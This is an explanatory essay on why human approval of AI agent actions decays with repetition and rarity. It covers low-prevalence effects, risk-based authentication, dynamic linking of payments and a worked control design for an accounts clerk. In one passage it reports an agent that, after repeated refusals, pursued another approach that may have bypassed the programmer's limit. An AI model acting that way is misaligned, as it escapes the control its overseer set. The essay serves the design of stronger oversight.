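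An experiment in *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) is more relevant because its participants, like the clerk, read text. They did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% (three, 15 or 60) were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the emails. Sawyer and Hancock called the implication a "prevalence paradox", in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them.

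One dangerous action in 300 is rarer still, at 0.33%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These frequencies are for each kind of item, not for illegal items overall. Similarly, the clerk might expect an occasional risky payment but overlook an email that attaches the payroll file, because she has never seen the agent propose one.

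The rarity of a target seems to affect what people decide more than what they can perceive. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one (their criterion), but their ability to distinguish targets from other things (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. A clerk affected in this way could recognise a dangerous email if someone asked her what was wrong with it, yet approve the same email during routine work.

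The laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for overseers. The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, and an overseer seldom gets such feedback. In some tasks without feedback, people start putting more things into a category when it becomes rare. A clerk who almost never saw a dangerous request might begin to refuse harmless ones. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

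Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials contained a target, and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. If they are right, a step-up might help by making the overseer stop and do something, but a few seconds at a fingerprint reader may not help much. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that making people wait before they could answer had not eliminated the effect in earlier research.

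Becker and colleagues reduced the effect by making targets seem more common. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of trials. The students found more of these targets when the researchers mixed in 50 trials with a known target, or inserted a block in which half the trials had one. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came mainly from the impression that targets were common, and that it carried over poorly to targets that looked different. Overseers' expectations about what they will find may therefore matter as much as the number of requests they see.

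Filters can make dangerous requests either more or less common among those the clerk reviews. If a filter removes 270 harmless requests and passes on the one dangerous request, the dangerous share rises from one in 300 to one in 30. She then has fewer requests to read and more reason to read them, so the worked example may understate the benefit. If the filter also blocked 89% of dangerous actions outright, but still sent her 30 requests a day, including any dangerous ones it failed to block, she would see a dangerous request about once every nine days, or one in 273 requests. The system would be much safer, but the clerk's review would again suffer because dangerous requests would be so rare.

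### Why no single number is safe

For some tasks, researchers can calculate how often an agent should ask for confirmation. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled when an agent should stop to ask if the aim is to finish as quickly as possible. Checking too often wastes time, while checking too rarely lets the agent build on a mistake that someone then has to find and correct. In a test with 48 people, their schedule reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

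A simplified version of this trade-off leads to a formula. Let each check take *c* seconds and each step *s* seconds, and let *p* be a small chance of error at each step. If the person checks every *k* steps, an error wastes about half of those steps on average. The extra time per step is

*c*/*k* + *p* × *s* × *k*/2

and this is smallest when

*k* = √(2*c*/(*p* × *s*))

With ten-second checks, 20-second steps and a 1% chance of error per step, the agent should ask every ten steps. If step-up authentication doubled the time for each check, it should ask about every 14 steps. The same method can't set a safe frequency for irreversible actions, such as emailing the payroll file to a stranger, because redoing the work doesn't repair the damage. The method also assumes that the overseer notices the error at every check, which is the main doubt about an overseer who approves by reflex.

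To set a safe frequency, an employer would need to know how likely its overseers are to catch a dangerous request under their actual working conditions. One of those conditions is the share of requests that are harmful. A team that tests unfamiliar software may see several harmful requests a day, while an accounts office may see one a year. If both receive 30 requests a day, the first team could stay alert while the second approves them by reflex. The share also changes whenever the employer adjusts its filter or replaces the agent, so the right frequency could change within months.

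The time between requests matters as well as their number. Over an eight-hour day, 300 evenly spaced requests would arrive every 96 seconds, and 30 would arrive every 16 minutes. Real requests bunch together, because an agent may ask for ten permissions while setting up one task and none for the next hour. Habituation is faster when repetitions are close together, so 30 requests in ten minutes could be worse than 60 spread over a day. No experiment described here varied the spacing of an agent's requests while keeping their number constant.

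If step-up authentication is slow, the overseer may switch the prompts off if she can, as many programmers have done with prompts that need only a click. But if she has to authenticate only to approve, refusing is quicker, which might make her more willing to refuse. This advantage disappears if refusing creates more work. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals the agent carried on with a different approach, and it was unclear whether it still stayed within the limit the programmer had tried to set. An agent that keeps asking could also pressure the overseer in the same way as prompt bombing, even without an attacker.

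The app-store experiment, in which the warnings changed, suggested that varied requests take longer to become familiar. If the clerk's agent uses the same box to ask about opening a folder and paying a supplier, every harmless folder request gives her practice at approving payments. Thirty requests in the same box might wear down her attention more than fifty that differed in appearance and in what she had to check. Nobody has measured how many extra requests a given amount of variety would offset.

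An employer could at least measure how well its own overseers perform. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long they take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also suggests testing overseers with proposals that contain a significant error and that the system intercepts before they can take effect. If overseers approve these, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the employer's policy allows. Such tests can change the behaviour they measure. In the worked example, one planted error a day would double the number of bad requests the clerk sees, so she might catch more of the real ones.

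## What keeps an authentication demand from becoming automatic?

An employer can start by removing the prompts that do little good, because employees can't respond by reflex to prompts they never see. With single sign-on, an employee authenticates once to a central login server, which then confirms their identity to each program they open. If logins expired every hour, this would cut the accounts clerk's 40 logins a day at five web services to eight.

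The central login also becomes more valuable to a thief, who can use one stolen session to open all five services. Having fewer logins is more certain to save time than to make people pay more attention to those that remain, since login frequency made no noticeable difference in Snyder and his co-authors' phishing experiment.

Permissions limited in scope and time can do the same for an AI agent's approval prompts. An agent that has to open 120 invoices can ask once for access to the invoice folder until the end of the day. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs. Google advises developers to adjust an agent's permissions as its task changes instead of setting them once. The best measured result comes from sandboxing, which works similarly and cut prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic.

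But someone has to predict what the agent will need. If the permission is too narrow, the prompts return, and if it is too broad, it resembles the rules that let Claude Code run any Python program. An expiry time limits how long a mistake lasts, but an agent can do a lot of damage in one afternoon. Letting it read the invoice folder but not change or delete anything there would help more.

### Asking only when something looks unusual

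Risk-based authentication compares each login with the user's earlier ones and demands more proof only if something, such as the location or the browser, is out of the ordinary. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested it on a year of login records from 3.3 million customers of Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company. They gave each login a risk score with a method that other researchers had published in 2016:

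risk = [p(x₁) / p(x₁ | user)] × [p(x₂) / p(x₂ | user)] × … × [p(user | attack) / p(user | genuine)]

Each *x* is a detail of the login. Each of the first fractions is that detail's share of all logins divided by its share of this user's logins. Suppose 20% of all logins come from a certain browser. If the clerk uses it for 90% of her logins, the browser contributes a factor of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, to the score. If she uses it for only 2%, the factor is 10, and the score is 45 times as high as in the first case.

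The last fraction divides the chance that an attack targets the user by the user's share of all genuine logins. The researchers usually assumed that attackers target everyone equally. Under that assumption, someone who logs in ten times as often as a colleague gets a tenth of the colleague's score when the other details are equally familiar.

The service requires more proof when the score passes a threshold. To see how much different thresholds would burden users, Wiefling and colleagues simulated attackers who already had the right password. Some logged in from anywhere in the world, some from the victim's country, and some also imitated the victim's likely location, device and browser. The table shows the typical number of logins per prompt for a genuine user with 12 earlier logins on record.

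| Attackers challenged | Attacker anywhere | Attacker in the same country | Attacker imitating the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | Never prompted | 12 | 12 |

Challenging 99% of attackers who imitate a user would mean prompting the typical user at one login in four, and challenging 99.9% would mean prompting at two logins in three. Ordinary two-factor authentication prompts at every login.

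Real attackers were harder to detect than simulated ones. Telenor's security team had identified 87 successful account takeovers. A threshold that detected 78% of them would have prompted the typical user once in six logins, and detecting 90% would have required a prompt at every login.

Authentication challenges stop many thieves, but not all. *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (2020) cites an analysis of Google's login data in which challenges that required a code stopped more than 90% of phishing attempts.

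Wiefling and colleagues replayed recorded logins, so they could count the prompts but not test whether people read them more carefully. People may not, because a customer who gets an extra prompt after logging in is nearly always right to treat it as a formality. If the service had prompted at 1% of the 12.5 million successful logins in the records, it would have sent 125,000 prompts, at most 87 of which could have involved a known takeover.

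### Out of practice

Risk-based authentication also prompts some users more often than others. At a threshold that challenged 99% of attackers in the victim's country, the typical daily user faced a prompt at every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less faced one almost every time. Wiefling and colleagues explain that browsers and network addresses are more likely to change during a long gap between logins.

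These infrequent users are also the least practised. Wiefling and colleagues warn that someone surprised by a challenge after several months may be unable to complete it. Similarly, the NIST employee who relied on a fingerprint reader forgot the password.

Rare demands are a problem when they depend on memory, such as a password or a security question, because people can forget the answer. They are less of a problem when someone only has to touch a key they carry every day. People can also get worse at judging whether a request is dangerous without noticing. Employees may need deliberate practice at this, which hundreds of harmless prompts don't provide.

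### Trusting the filter

If a service asks only about unusual logins, it lets the ones it considers ordinary through without asking. Users have to trust the way it tells them apart, which they can't inspect and which may behave strangely. In *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, Makowski and Pöhn (2023) created 14 accounts at Google, Amazon and Facebook and logged in to them under increasingly suspicious conditions.

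Several of these conditions rarely triggered a check. When the researchers appeared to log in to Google from another continent too soon after the previous login for anyone to have travelled there, Google challenged only the accounts that had required a phone number at registration. When they allowed enough time for the journey, it challenged all five accounts. The second test followed two days without a login, which may explain the difference, but a filter is hard to rely on if it challenges more accounts after a possible journey than after an impossible one.

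Amazon sometimes asked for the password again and added a puzzle meant to stop bots. Makowski and Pöhn point out that this would not deter the attacker in this scenario, who already knows the password. Facebook let some unusual logins through and blocked others without explanation.

The accounts were new and fictitious, and the main tests lasted two months, so the services might treat an established customer differently. The companies may also have changed their systems since 2022. But the results show why an employer should test its filter with simulated attacks instead of assuming the filter is safe because it rarely prompts users.

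An employer also has to decide how sensitive the filter should be. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) criticises many proposals for concentrating on detection accuracy and paying little attention to weighing fraud losses against customers' time and inconvenience. In its simplest form, that comparison says to ask for authentication when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

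where *p* is the chance that the payment is fraudulent, *d* the chance that authentication would stop it, *L* the loss, and *c* the cost of asking. Twelve seconds of the clerk's time at $15 an hour costs five cents. For a $2,000 payment and a 90% chance of stopping the fraud, she should authenticate whenever the chance of fraud exceeds one in 36,000.

By that rule, she would have to authenticate for nearly every large payment. If needless prompts make people less careful with later ones, *c* should include that damage as well as the five cents, but nobody seems to have measured it.

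### Quicker logins, quicker mistakes

Passkeys and fingerprint readers make each demand easier to meet, which reduces the temptation to share passwords or keep sessions open. In the keystroke model, filling in the password automatically cut login time by more than half. But reducing the effort may also make it easier to respond without thinking.

The risk of touching a fingerprint reader by reflex depends on what the touch does. It is harmless on a forged login page, because a passkey doesn't work there. It is dangerous when it approves a payment, because the reader will accept the touch whoever the payee is. An employer can therefore make routine logins as quick as possible but should be more cautious about making approvals quick. This advice is based on how the technology works, not on a comparison of how carefully people behave with passkeys and passwords.

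People also lose their phones and keys, so services need another way to let them back in, which a thief can try to use too. *SoK* (2024), a survey of web authentication, describes how Google imposes a waiting period during manual account recovery so that the owner has time to deny the request. It adds that users often fail to recognise malicious sign-in attempts.

### Showing what the approval covers

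Article 5 of the EU's 2018 payment rules, reproduced in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, ties each authentication to the payment it approves, which is called dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication then produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee.

Dynamic linking prevents malware from reusing the clerk's approval for a different payment. But if the malware changes the account number before the bank generates the code, the bank shows her the wrong account, and the payment is safe only if she notices the change.

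In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008), AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues used a simulated bank to study whether people notice altered payment details. The bank sent a text message containing the payment details and a code. Participants were supposed to compare the details with the payment they had intended and enter the code only if they matched. Three of the researchers reported the main results in a later paper, *Display Security for Online Transactions* (2010). Attacks that changed half the digits of the account number succeeded 21% of the time, while those that changed only one digit in eight succeeded 61% of the time.

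The gap between these figures suggests that most people did look. Someone who never read the number would have missed both changes, so if the two groups of attacks were otherwise comparable, skipping the check can explain at most about 21% of participants' responses. The other 40 percentage points must come from people who looked but missed the one wrong digit, and telling them to be more careful might not help much.

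A thief would also struggle to obtain an account whose number differs from the supplier's by one digit. Two random eight-digit numbers differ in about seven places on average, so a real substitution could be easier to spot than either one tested. On the other hand, the participants knew they had a checking task. Alzomai and colleagues argue that repeating the check for every payment is tedious and can lead to apathy, but their figures don't show how detection changed with repetition.

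One proposal is to let software do the comparison. The customer photographs the payment on the computer screen, and the phone compares it with the bank's text message. In a trial with 12 people, the phone read the photograph correctly in 49 of 60 attempts. Failing in nearly one attempt in five would be a serious problem, since frequent false alarms teach people to ignore real ones.

Banks have since automated a different comparison, checking whether the payee's name matches the account. Providers in the euro area have had to offer this check on euro transfers since 9 October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Customers no longer have to find a mismatch themselves, but they still have to decide what to do when the bank reports one.

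Checking the payee and amount, however carefully, doesn't help customers who have been deceived about whom to pay, because the screen shows what they expect. In The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026), a banking consultant attributes about 70% of fraud in credit transfers to customers tricked into authorising the payment. The same consultant says that card payments with strong authentication have about half the fraud rate of those without it, but this doesn't show that authentication halves fraud, because the payments that skip it differ in other ways.

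Some people don't read warnings about such scams either. In a survey connected with the payments company Tunic Pay and reported by The Paypers, only 33% of UK adults said they read fraud warnings before making a payment. This is weak evidence because the company has a commercial interest and the survey relies on people's own reports.

### Approving a whole plan

One approval can also cover a group of actions, which reduces interruptions and gives people more context for each decision. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that agents finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes for review together. They draw on earlier research and did not test any of their proposals on people overseeing agents.

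European payment rules already allow something similar for a batch of payments, where the code has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. But if the clerk approves €9,000 for one supplier and €1,000 for another, malware could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the payees, so the wording of the rule alone wouldn't invalidate the code. A safer design would tie the code to each amount and the account that receives it.

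An agent's plan is even looser, because it usually describes the work in ordinary language. Claude Code users often reject plans, but a good plan doesn't guarantee good actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do.

Software could enforce the plan by stopping any action it doesn't cover, much as a bank rejects a code if the payment amount has changed. This is feasible for "pay these 16 invoices", where software can compare each payment with a list. It is much harder for "tidy up the supplier records", because it is unclear whether that includes deleting records.

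Some agent platforms give reviewers more options than "allow" and "deny". LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer edit a proposed action, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return the action to a person, who can change its details or add information. Someone who corrects an amount has read it, but reviewers can still approve without editing, so the option alone doesn't ensure that they read the request.

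Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking overseers to record their own decision before they see the agent's. The clerk could enter the amount she expected to pay from the original invoice, and the software could compare it with the agent's figure. Like number matching, this requires information, so it can't be done by reflex. It also uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike designs that make them rely less on AI.

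### Keeping attention for serious requests

An employer could reserve a separate procedure for serious actions, such as a hardware key that the clerk uses only to pay new suppliers, so that approving harmless requests doesn't train her to approve harmful ones. The results for warnings that change their appearance give some support for this. The procedure also has to stay rare, because if the clerk needs the key 20 times a day, it will become as familiar as clicking to approve.

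The software must refuse any grave action that skips the procedure, because people may not react when a safeguard is missing, as happened with the bank customers whose pictures were missing. No study of people who oversee agents seems to have tested a procedure reserved for grave actions.

Rest and rotation change the overseer's working conditions rather than the prompt. The brain-scanner and app-store experiments suggested that rest restores some of the attention people lose. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and moving people between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. Working without AI some of the time would also keep the clerk practised at handling invoices, so she could still recognise a mistake.

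The refusal rates from Anthropic's experiment give a rough idea of what rotation might achieve. At those rates, one clerk who reviews 100 requests has an 11% chance of refusing a dangerous one. If two clerks review 50 each, the chance is 17%, but both arrangements would still miss most of the dangerous requests. The estimate assumes that repetition caused the decline in refusals, and rotation requires a second person who understands the work.

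Planted tests are fake dangerous requests that an overseer should refuse. Airports use the same idea in baggage screening, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The screener has to report them and then learns that they were tests. The tests let the airport measure screeners' performance and make weapons seem less rare. It is harder to establish that the tests help screeners find real weapons, since airports seldom hear about the weapons that screeners miss.

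The tests should resemble the full range of real dangers, because the extra targets in Becker and his co-authors' experiments helped people little in spotting targets that looked different. A clerk tested only with planted payments to unfamiliar accounts may get better at spotting those and still miss an email with the payroll file attached.

Choosing how often to test the clerk involves a compromise. Suppose she reviews 600 requests a month and one is dangerous. Planting one bad request a day would raise the share of bad requests from one in 600 to about one in 30, but her performance on the tests would then be a poor guide to how she would do without them. Planting one a week would affect her behavior less, but it would take longer to measure her performance. Someone who catches only half of the planted requests has a 25% chance of catching two in a row and a 3% chance of catching five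 in a row.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed tests to trigger a break, rotation or retraining. They also warn that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their scores. An employer that punishes missed tests should expect a clerk to refuse anything unfamiliar, including legitimate payments.

### One agent in an accounts office

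Suppose the clerk's agent performs 300 actions on a typical day. Singapore's guidance on agents recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies. Her employer could apply those principles as follows.

| What the agent does | Actions a day | Control | Times the clerk responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads invoices, matches them with orders, drafts emails and payments | 250 | Runs freely | 0 |
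| Sends emails to known suppliers, corrects their contact details | 32 | A click for each batch of eight | 4 |
| Pays known suppliers | 16 | One step-up for the daily batch | 1 |
| Pays a new supplier or changes a supplier's bank details | 2 | A separate step-up for each | 2 |
| Sends payroll data outside the company, deletes records or changes its own permissions | None permitted | Blocked | 0 |

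The clerk responds seven times a day instead of 300. The actions that need no response are safe mainly because the agent can only read the invoice folder and save drafts elsewhere, and a draft does no harm until someone approves it. The agent's permission also expires at six o'clock.

She sees each recipient, message and attachment in the four batches of emails, and can remove or edit any item before she clicks. The daily payment batch appears on her phone, which the agent can't control. The bank's software takes the names, accounts and amounts from the payments, not from the agent's summary, and ties her approval to every line. She then confirms with her fingerprint.

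To pay a new supplier, the clerk calls the number in the signed contract and asks for the last four digits of the supplier's account. She types them into her phone and touches a hardware key that she uses for nothing else. If someone has substituted a random account, its last four digits have a one in 10,000 chance of matching. The call might take ten minutes, which is too long for every email but reasonable for a payment the company may never recover. The call won't protect the company if the contract is fraudulent.

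The employer also has to check the actions that nobody reviews. A colleague could examine ten of these free actions each day, chosen at random, or 200 in a month of 20 working days. If all 200 were harmless, the employer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the free actions were harmful. But with 250 free actions a day, 1.5% is nearly four harmful actions daily. The sample could easily miss a rare fault, though it would reveal a common one, so the strict limits on what the agent can do matter more than the sampling.

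For every request that reaches the clerk, the system logs exactly what she saw, when it appeared, when and how she responded, whether she opened the attachments or other details, and how many requests she had already handled that day. It also records who authenticated and which action the authentication covered, so that a later investigation doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs of failing attention that such a log could reveal. The clerk's review times may fall while her approval rate stays the same, or she may spend no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones. She may also stop looking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are untested as measures of how well people oversee agents, and each can have an innocent cause. For example, someone who has handled the same supplier for years needs less time to check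 an invoice.

A very short time between an authentication request and its approval suggests that the user didn't read the whole request. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word request takes 15 seconds to read, so a user who approves it after two seconds almost certainly hasn't read all of it. A long delay is weak evidence that the user did read it, since they may have been away from the screen.

The employer therefore adds one planted request a week, which the system intercepts if she approves it. If she misses two out of five, a colleague takes over the approvals for a week, and the employer checks whether a careful reader could have recognised the danger in the requests she missed.
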